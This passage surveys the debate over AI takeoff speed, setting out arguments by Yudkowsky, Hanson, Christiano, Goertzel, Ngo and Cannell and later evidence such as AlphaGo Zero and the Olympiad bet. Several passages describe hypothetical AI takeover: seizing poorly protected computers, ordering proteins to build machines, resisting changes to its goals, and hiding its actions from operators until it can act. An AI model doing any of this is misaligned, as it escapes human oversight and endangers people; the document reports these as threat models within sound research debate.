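For an AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was loose, because neutrons do the same thing every time, while an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to keep inventing new ones. In 2013 he added that he meant the pile as a simple case to start with before a complicated one, not as evidence about AI.

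He also noted that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, from the breakdown of other atoms. The pile needed these neutrons to get *k* above 1, so it grew slowly enough to control. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would resemble the real pile, while one that could improve by rewriting its code or renting more computers would resemble the dangerous pile driven by immediate neutrons alone.

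Yudkowsky explained half a century of failure by saying that existing programs fell short of 1. A compiler translates programs into instructions a machine can run, and some compilers also make those programs faster. You can run such a compiler on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and so gives it time to find a few more savings on the next attempt. The total gain goes to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

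EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, went further because some of its rules of thumb could rewrite rules, including themselves. It won a championship in a war game called *Traveller* without having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer new ones, even with Lenat helping, and it eventually stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO could change itself but had little understanding of which changes would help. This explains the failure, but it also means he had no working example of a program with a *k* above 1.

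### What evolution suggested

Yudkowsky's best evidence that small changes to a mind can bring large rewards was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and the human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees can't learn algebra.

The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The last steps should have taken longest if every step up in intelligence had needed far more work from evolution than the step before. Yudkowsky wrote that our ancestors "fell up the stairs", and he suspected a cascade in which modelling other people's minds led to language, language led to politics, and politics rewarded those who could outwit their rivals.

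Yudkowsky discussed two objections to this in 2013. The first is that evolution may have started favouring intelligence much more strongly, so that the later steps took more selection than their dates suggest. He accepted that this had probably happened to some degree. But a mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has only roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole species. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance, and takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny benefits, most of them would have disappeared.

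The second, more serious doubt is that much of the difference between us and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets people build on what others have learned. A species can acquire language only once, so an AI that started out with everything humans know might have no similar jump ahead of it. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have only just crossed this threshold, since we can talk but can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another, as AIs might.

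This shows that another jump is possible, but Yudkowsky needed to show more than that. Humans are the only species we know of that built a civilisation, and they acquired better brains and better ways of sharing knowledge over the same few million years. In 2008 he said himself that the comparison with chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold in intelligence.

### Speed, insight and spare computers

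Yudkowsky also thought computers had advantages nobody was using yet. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He calculated that a mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

When Yudkowsky was seventeen, he based his whole argument on speed. Computers were doubling in speed every eighteen months, so he asked what would happen once computers did the research. The first doubling would take eighteen months. The researchers would then be twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. The speed would become infinite after three years.

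By 2008 he found this "horrifyingly naive", and by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He also accepted that fast thinkers might have to wait for experiments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, for example, would mostly be held up waiting for telescope time. But he pointed out that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which suggests that people are what slows down most fields.

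A second advantage was insight, Yudkowsky's word for a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as Newton's calculus did. He expected the biggest jump, the real foom, when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it. It could then come up with new designs instead of only adjusting the one people had given it.

The third was spare computing power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose current plans for improving itself would take another fifty years. The AI then takes over thousands of poorly protected computers on the internet, or rents them. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement also has a larger effect because it applies to all the new machines. The extra computing power alone might raise the AI's *k* from below 1 to above 1.

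Evolution took about five million years to make our ancestors' brains five times as large. Yudkowsky wrote that a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. How much the extra hardware would help depends on the program. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc, Lenat's later project to type common sense into a computer by hand, even if it ran on a machine the size of the Moon.

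### Returns on thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to turn these ideas into a question that others could study. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI would gain by using the ability it already had to improve itself. He described three possible answers.

If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Each gain is much harder to achieve than the last, and even a million copies of a brilliant scientist accomplish little more than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually and people have some chance to react. He took this to be roughly Hanson's view. If *k* is far above 1 and there is little delay between rounds, the result is an intelligence explosion.

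The historical evidence doesn't clearly favour any of these. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to raise its rating at a steady rate, which looks like a fizzle. But better programming also helped a great deal. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, and Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 with about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky suspected that science in many fields was advancing no faster than before.

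He argued that people should look for the causes behind all of these trends, write down possible curves for the returns, and reject any curve that doesn't fit the past. They shouldn't pick whichever trend resembled the future they already expected. The paper doesn't do this analysis. It gives no estimate of *k* for an AI and presents the whole subject as an open problem. Yudkowsky remained confident that the returns were large, but his reasons were still mostly the ones from 2008.

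### The exponent

A simple equation shows why the returns matter so much:

dI/dt = cI^a

Here, I is the AI's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. The number c sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much being smarter helps the AI become smarter. In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, so all three AIs begin by improving at 10% a year.

| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
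|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After ten years the three are still fairly close. When a is 0.5, the AI keeps getting smarter, but by a smaller percentage each year. When a is 1, it grows by the same percentage each year, like money earning compound interest. When a is 1.5, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, and all the doublings fit into twenty years.

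The equation is only an illustration. No real AI could become infinitely intelligent, there is no agreed unit for I, and Yudkowsky didn't believe that equations like this could describe a self-improving AI. But it helps show that people disagree mainly over the exponent, a. People who expect good ideas to run out quickly assume a low value of a, while those who expect a foom usually assume a high one.

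One reader complained that the compound-interest equation allows any growth rate, so there is no sharp line between fast and slow. If a is exactly 1 but c is 10 a year, the AI becomes about 22,000 times as intelligent in one year, which most people would call a fast takeoff.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses the same equation and considers what might determine the exponent. In one model from economics, it is 1 + λ − β. Lambda (λ) measures how much faster research goes when there are more researchers. It is 1 if doubling their number doubles the pace, and lower if they get in each other's way. Beta (β) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AIs do the research and make themselves more efficient, the same computers can run more of them, which adds researchers. With λ at 0.8, growth runs away if β is 0.5,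 which makes the exponent 1.3, but not if β is 1, which makes it 0.8.

The paper also finds that this kind of equation makes runaway growth look too easy because it leaves out the time each round takes. If it takes at least a month to build and test each new AI, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. AI could still improve extremely fast, but the curve can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. This supports Yudkowsky's point about delayed neutrons, and it means a foom depends on how long training and testing take as well as on how clever the AI is.

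### One winner and one attempt

Yudkowsky thought that the first AI to take off could end up more powerful than everyone else combined. The equation shows how a small head start might lead to this. If a rival project starts one year after the leader and a is 1, the leader is always about 1.1 times as intelligent as the rival. If a is 1.5, the ratio grows from 1.2 in year 10 to four in year 19.

Hanson had listed reasons why one competitor might pull far ahead of the rest. In an exchange the two later reprinted, Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor can turn its output into new resources for itself. He also noted that several companies can copy a good design, whereas an AI that takes over the internet's unprotected computers can keep other AIs out of them. Hanson doubted that any single project would get so far ahead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano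 On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Paul Christiano later became the main defender of a gradual takeoff.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a company, university, hedge fund or government builds an AI whose improvements don't level off. It grows for a time, which could be seconds or years, without yet being a superintelligence. Then it learns to predict how proteins fold (the AI system AlphaFold largely solved this problem in 2020, without any takeoff). It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machines. After that it no longer needs people, and what happens next depends on its goals.

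He thought this could end well, since an AI with good goals could use the same power to help people. But he expected most possible goals to be bad for us, and he expected almost any AI to protect the goals it had. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would resist having that goal changed, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. He also expected almost any AI to seek more energy, materials and computing power, since these are useful for nearly every purpose. The usual name for this idea is *instrumental convergence*.

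These claims explain why Yudkowsky believed that an AI's makers had to get its goals right the first time, before it took off. Engineers normally learn from failures, but an AI that had overtaken its makers would have a reason and the means to stop them from correcting it. He therefore put little trust in plans to watch what an AI did and restrain it if something went wrong.

A slower takeoff would give people time to find and fix mistakes in weaker systems. But some AI would still be the first one strong enough to resist correction, and whatever its makers had learned from the weaker systems would have to hold for it too.

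## Who on the forum disagreed about takeoff, and why?

Members disputed the idea of a fast takeoff from the start. Hanson argued against it in the same exchange of posts where Yudkowsky set it out. Later critics included a leading alignment researcher, a graphics programmer and a former research director of Yudkowsky's own institute. They doubted that one system would leave everyone else behind within weeks and with little warning, though nearly all of them expected AI to be important.

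### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools that help improve one another and spends millions on improving them together. It keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

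He accepted that tools can improve each other, and that a set of them may get better very quickly for a while. But these bursts usually run out. He counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

The closest thing to a real UberTool that Hanson knew of was the team of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why people who wouldn't bet on UberTool should worry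 that a small team of AIs would improve itself and take over the world.

In the comments that he and Hanson reprinted, Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. He thought even farming set too low a standard. If an invention did look much larger than farming, he saw no reason why its effects should be smaller. Engelbart's tools fell far short of that scale. They made his staff quicker at some tasks but did not improve the brains that had to invent the next tool.

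This explains why Engelbart failed, but it doesn't show that an AI would succeed. Hanson was asking for evidence that an AI's changes to itself would be much more powerful than the computer mouse.

### A fast transition that everyone shares

Hanson himself forecast much faster economic growth. He divided human history into growth modes, periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. It doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. The first change made growth about 250 times faster and the second about 65 times faster. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every few weeks or months. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

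Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that growth might suddenly become far faster than anything in history, but they disagreed about who would benefit. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He attributed the smaller advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards. Competitors copy what works, and a firm that buys parts from other firms shares its gains with them. He expected the gains from the next transition to be shared too. He put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

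Yudkowsky thought three growth modes were too few to extrapolate from. Past cases are a good guide when the next case has the same causes, as when a builder estimates the cost of one more house. He didn't think an AI that rewrites itself belonged in the same group as farming and the steam engine.

Hanson also objected that anyone can invent a new concept, such as recursion or optimisation power, and use it to tell a story about the far future. He wanted people to try such concepts on familiar cases first, and to rely on them for distant ones only if they had proved more useful than the concepts economists already had. Yudkowsky replied that all of the economists' data came from people with the same kind of brain, so a model might fit all of it and still fail once brains began to change. Both had a point, because nobody had any data on minds that redesigned themselves. The old models might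 well fail for such minds, and nobody could check the new one.

Hanson expected whole brain emulation to cause the transition, because people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need machines to scan it in fine detail, models of how each type of brain cell behaves, and computers powerful enough to run the copy. Once running a copy cost less than paying a worker, firms could add workers as fast as factories could make computers. Computer prices fall fairly predictably, so if computers were the last of the three to be ready, many firms would see the change coming and prepare for it.

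Yudkowsky thought programmers would write an AI before anyone copied a brain. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, argued that even brain emulation could produce a single winner, because the first project to succeed could copy its best researchers thousands of times, run the copies faster than ordinary people, and have them work on the next improvement instead of selling their labour.

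### Insight or content

Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement over whether there would be one winner or many rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to account for most of it. Hanson thought a capable mind needs to pick up an enormous number of separate facts, skills and methods. He therefore liked Cyc, the hand-typed store of common sense that Yudkowsky dismissed. He thought programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He compared a mind to a city. New York is valuable because of its vast number of buildings, businesses and connections, and nobody expects a small team with a brilliant theory of cities to build a better one in the desert.

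If content matters most, no small project can make all it needs. It has to buy or copy most of it from others, who advance with it. Yudkowsky replied that programs with different designs could hardly use each other's knowledge, and that AI projects mostly built their systems from scratch. He also argued that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain, so evolution can't have put much separate content there. But the genome only has to describe a brain that can learn. A child with a good genome still needs years of teaching to become a physicist, and that teaching draws on the kind of shared content Hanson had in mind.

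Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The question was whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly dominate a much larger part of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave this shift little weight because he thought whoever holds the more unusual view tends to gain votes in such debates.

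The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2013, sided with Hanson, but only on the condition that superintelligence was possible. He observed that clever people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to become any cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. His readers answered that clever people can't edit their own brains the way programmers can already edit software, and that a process can level off far above the human range. The second reply seems decisive against Caplan's version of the point, because the fact that growth must stop somewhere gives no reason to think it will stop near the human level.

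### A builder's objection

Ben Goertzel had a more personal reason to object, because he was trying to build the kind of AI that frightened Yudkowsky's supporters. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he held the title of director of research at the institute for a time. When he blogged about his work two years later, many commenters said they hoped it would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

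He wrote that he couldn't find a clear argument for the idea anywhere, so he put one together from what he had heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
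4. Unless the AI's makers have proved in advance that it is friendly, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first step plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over time and vary widely today, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some AI had clearly shown general intelligence at the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

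He therefore wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. People could then decide whether to go on, stop, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what human minds can.) He saw no prospect of the proof the institute wanted. Any proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and nobody knew how to write "safe" as a precise mathematical goal.

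The plan works only if the toddlers and butlers don't take off themselves. Goertzel knew that he and the institute disagreed about this, and he relied on his judgment as a builder, without a calculation to support it. He was also more worried about cruel people misusing early systems than about the systems themselves. Some LessWrong readers found his calm puzzling, because he accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. He named Hanson, Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as others who had heard the institute's idea and rejected it. Bostrom was a poor example, at least in hindsight, since his 2014 book *Superintelligence* came much closer to the institute's position.

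### A slow takeoff that isn't slow

Paul Christiano gave the case for a gradual takeoff its standard form in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

The word "slow" is misleading here. At about 3% growth a year, the world economy takes roughly 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, contrasts Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate for Bostrom.

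A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a simple model in which human workers produce 100 units a year, AI can do any of their work, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

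The economy almost exactly doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this case falls on Christiano's line between slow and fast takeoff. In year 1 the growth figures would look ordinary. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would grow by only 12.5% over four years before doubling in the next year, which is a fast takeoff.

Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He thought the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He therefore expected weaker systems to have transformed the economy by the time a superintelligence arrives, and the project that builds it to be competing with others that have nearly the same technology. He thought that most inventions fitted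 this pattern and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception. But he once put the chance of a slow takeoff at only about 70%.

He considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for the other side. He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability to do science appeared later, in humans, almost by accident. Companies, by contrast, will try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can. A chimpanzee that engineers had built to be useful would be nothing like a real one, and the gap between it and its successor would be smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

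Some members objected to measuring takeoff by economic output at all, because people could lose control of AI before it had much effect on growth, and so without any warning from economic figures.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat and then argued with its author. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is one of the fullest statements of their disagreement.

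Yudkowsky granted that there is always some earlier version, as Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But he denied that the earlier version must have a similar effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. No chimpanzee had got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and he knew of no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

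He also described thresholds outside the technology itself. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to behave well and wait until it could hide everything, when it could act. A small change in ability would then produce an enormous change in behaviour. He saw a similar effect in regulation. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference while approval took so much longer.

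This gave Yudkowsky a very different picture of the years before a takeoff. Christiano had described the fast view as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said he didn't expect 3,000% at any point. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI killed everyone in seconds.

On chimpanzees, he thought Christiano had explained why AI might develop differently from human intelligence, but not why it would develop smoothly. He argued that, whatever evolution selected for, the step from ape to human still showed that small design changes can produce very broad abilities. He admitted that the AI of the time, which learned shallower patterns from huge amounts of data, had developed somewhat more as Christiano described.

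Yudkowsky's examples show that the second step of Christiano's argument can fail, but not how often it does. Amazon and Bitcoin are famous because they were unusual, and Christiano needed the step to hold only as a strong tendency. He also thought the tendency was strongest where many companies compete for the same market, because each has a reason to adopt every small improvement as soon as it is available. DeepMind's AlphaGo made a sudden leap and beat the best human Go players, but no large industry had been trying to win at Go.

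Similar disagreements over single results continued that autumn. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky called one item in October an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. In November he brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from far less play than earlier ones. He thought this falsified Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was right. The two eventually agreed to bet on how soon an AI would do well enough at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

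### Ngo's complaint about abstractions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, pressed Yudkowsky in the same weeks on the question of method that Hanson had raised in 2008. He thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake twice, first by relying on recursive self-improvement in the debate with Hanson, and by 2021 by relying on consequentialism, the idea that a powerful mind picks its actions by the results it expects. Both are strong, simple abstractions, and Ngo thought that both become much messier in the real world. In his view, Yudkowsky left out the mess and so each time predicted a jump from having very little of something to a great deal of it, with no period in between when people could learn and prepare. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, had already made self-improvement less important than Yudkowsky expected, because researchers found they could get powerful systems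 by training larger networks.

According to Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky replied that he had never said AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement, so the success of deep learning was not strong evidence against the idea. This reply is hard to reconcile with his concept of a seed AI, which was supposed to begin improving itself well below the human level. It fits better with his 2008 posts, in which programmers do most of the early work.

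Ngo then asked what new predictions Yudkowsky's theory made. He thought a deep theory should make correct predictions that people can check, as evolution did. Yudkowsky answered that his theory predicts things like people wanting some outcomes more than others, which everyone already knew. He said there were only two big examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would end up using some other theory without admitting it. That may be true, but the answer is awkward for Yudkowsky, who has argued that beliefs should tell us what experiences to expect. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* similarly describes the dispute as being over whether these ideas apply to the real world as cleanly as Yudkowsky believes.

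He made some more definite forecasts when Ngo pushed him. He didn't think anyone could get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without the world ending. He wouldn't be surprised by online companions that held very humanlike conversations, because nobody needs a regulator's permission to release them. But he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market. Such companions now exist, and people can pay for rides in driverless cars.

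They also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky predicted that governments would neither prepare for AI nor coordinate competently around it. He had just watched them handle Covid, and even a gradual takeoff would not have reassured him much. Ngo asked whether governments might behave differently after a century's worth of change in ten years, but Yudkowsky said he didn't expect anything close to that much change before the end.

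### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who had worked on graphics programming and neuroscience, tried to settle part of the argument with physics. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argued that the human brain is close to the best computer that could run on about ten watts. If so, hardware will have used up most of its room for improvement by the time AI matches the brain. If the brain instead fell a million times short of the physical limits, hardware could still improve about a million-fold after that point.

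The calculation starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 0.02 electronvolts of heat. Cannell argued that a switch has to use closer to 1 electronvolt to work quickly and reliably. A synapse, the junction between two brain cells, does something like a multiplication, which takes thousands of charged particles. Sending signals along the brain's wiring also takes energy. From these figures, he estimated that the brain's energy efficiency was within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. Yudkowsky had said that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

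In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (April 2023), Cannell applied this to a takeoff. An AI that improves its own design has to train the new version, and training takes computing power. He estimated that a human-level AI would need between 10^24 and 10^26 calculations to train, and that each further level would need ten times as many as the one before. All the world's high-end AI chips, which he put at under a million, could do about 10^26 a day. If human level takes 10^26, even an AI that seized all of those chips couldn't finish training one level above human within a week. If it takes 10^24, the AI could get through two levels and part of a third. There are far more chips now, and Cannell said that this would shift the estimate.

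He also thought a large jump in software was unlikely, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution had repeatedly produced similar neural networks. He concluded that a foom was "possible but unlikely".

A member called DaemonicSigil disputed the physics in Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, which treats the energy that represents a bit as lost whenever the machine erases it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that the laws of physics allow a machine to recover most of that energy. On this account, multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, against Cannell's estimate of about 6,000. Cannell answered that recovering the energy requires reversible computers, which nobody knows how to build at a useful scale, and that he had only meant conventional machines. He agreed that he should have said so every time.

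Yudkowsky had a simpler objection. A single signal across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules, and the cell then has to pump them back. He couldn't see how a machine that worked like that could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and updates the strength of its connection, so it does much more than flip one bit.

Another member, who had found Cannell convincing enough to give a talk on his ideas, offered a prize for checking them. The best-known entry used ordinary coaxial cable as a counterexample. Cannell had put the least energy needed to move a bit one millimetre along a wire at about 10 femtojoules, but the cable's published specifications imply about 0.06, nearly 200 times less. Computer chips use 10 or more, but for engineering reasons. By the time *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners, the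 member who had offered the prize had become "much more skeptical" of the theory.

Physicists outside the forum offered some support to each side. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy because the brain uses so much of it. He adds that physicists in his field regard reversible computing as a non-starter, which supports Cannell's decision to leave it out.

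But the more damaging reply was that energy hardly matters. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another of Cannell's 2023 posts, pointed out that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a commenter noted that a machine using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs a few dollars an hour. Cannell largely agreed and said the shortage of chips was by far the tighter limit.

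The argument holds only for the first days or weeks. An AI that needs new chips and long training runs can't become vastly more capable overnight, unless it finds a much better algorithm. Cannell expected AI to pass the human level, with mostly smooth progress leading to a singularity in about 2048.

### The main points of disagreement

| Question | Reasons to expect a fast takeoff | Reasons to expect a slower or shared one |
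|---|---|---|
| Will one system win, or many advance together? | Yudkowsky: an AI that reinvests its gains in itself turns a small lead into a huge one. | Hanson: ideas leak, rivals copy them, and firms depend on each other's products. |
| Does ability come from insight or from accumulated content? | Yudkowsky: small genetic changes turned an ape into a species that could do physics. | Hanson: minds need a vast stock of knowledge that no single project can produce. Cannell: they also need long and costly training. |
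| Will weaker versions have nearly as much effect? | Yudkowsky: an AI may do little until it crosses a threshold, such as being able to hide its actions completely. | Christiano: companies will make each version as useful as they can, so the last step will be small. |
| How much warning will people get? | Yudkowsky: economic growth may look normal until the end, and governments would waste a warning anyway. | Christiano: weaker AI will have transformed the world first. Goertzel: researchers can learn from early systems and then decide what to do. |

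## How has the argument about takeoff fared against events?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008, no AI system was general enough to test either man's view. Since then, neural networks have beaten the best Go players, learned to write and program, and begun to help their makers build the next models. No AI has taken off in Yudkowsky's sense. But events have settled some of the smaller disagreements, and many members now expect to see the largest one settled within a few years.

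### Go without human games

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned first by imitating moves from human games and then by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero's success supported his view over Hanson's. Hanson had expected ability to depend on a vast stock of accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero played Go better than people did without using any of the knowledge they had built up over centuries. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, and a single laboratory had built it.

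Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools for tasks like sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that these tools far outperformed people working by hand but had never added up to anything close to general intelligence. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool.

Go also suits this method unusually well. A computer can play millions of games against itself and determine who won each one, so the program easily generates its own training data, which nobody can do for running a company or a clinical trial. DeepMind's lead didn't last long either. It published the method, and within a year Facebook had used it to build a superhuman Go program, much as Hanson would have expected. And although AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play, it couldn't change the learning method that people had designed for it.

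### Learning from everyone's writing

The systems that changed most people's minds about AI learned from humans. A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Its makers then train it with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for doing tasks well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction errors fell smoothly as they increased the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power.

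Hanson was right that a capable mind would need a huge amount of content, most of it produced by other people. But he liked Cyc, whose staff typed that content in by hand, and the method that worked was far simpler. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view that a few general ideas would matter most. Hanson also expected whole brain emulation to come first, which looks wrong.

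Yudkowsky's seed AI, a weak program that rewrites its own code until it is clever, hasn't appeared. Companies built today's models by spending more on chips and data and by hiring researchers, and several did so at about the same time. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and published its method. Yudkowsky can answer that a takeoff begins only once AI does the research, which it didn't do until recently.

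### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's exchange in November 2021 led to a bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their experimental language models had each solved five of that year's six problems. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Neither solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. Christiano had separately estimated a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests.

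Yudkowsky thought gold at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so by Bayes' theorem the result should at least double anyone's odds that Yudkowsky was the better judge of this question. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by only about 10% (0.92 divided by 0.84). The win is some evidence that AI was improving faster than Christiano expected, but not much. It is also evidence only about speed. Two rivals reached the same score in the same week, which looks more like the competitive world Christiano expected than one where a single project leaves everyone behind.

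### *AI 2027* and its critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gave dates for the takeoff. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company's AI becomes better at programming than any human. Copies of this AI speed up the company's research, and each new model speeds it up further, until the company has a superintelligence around the end of the year. In one ending the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow AI development in time to prevent that.

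The story came with a supporting forecast based partly on *time horizons*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If horizons keep doubling, AI will eventually handle projects that take people months or years.

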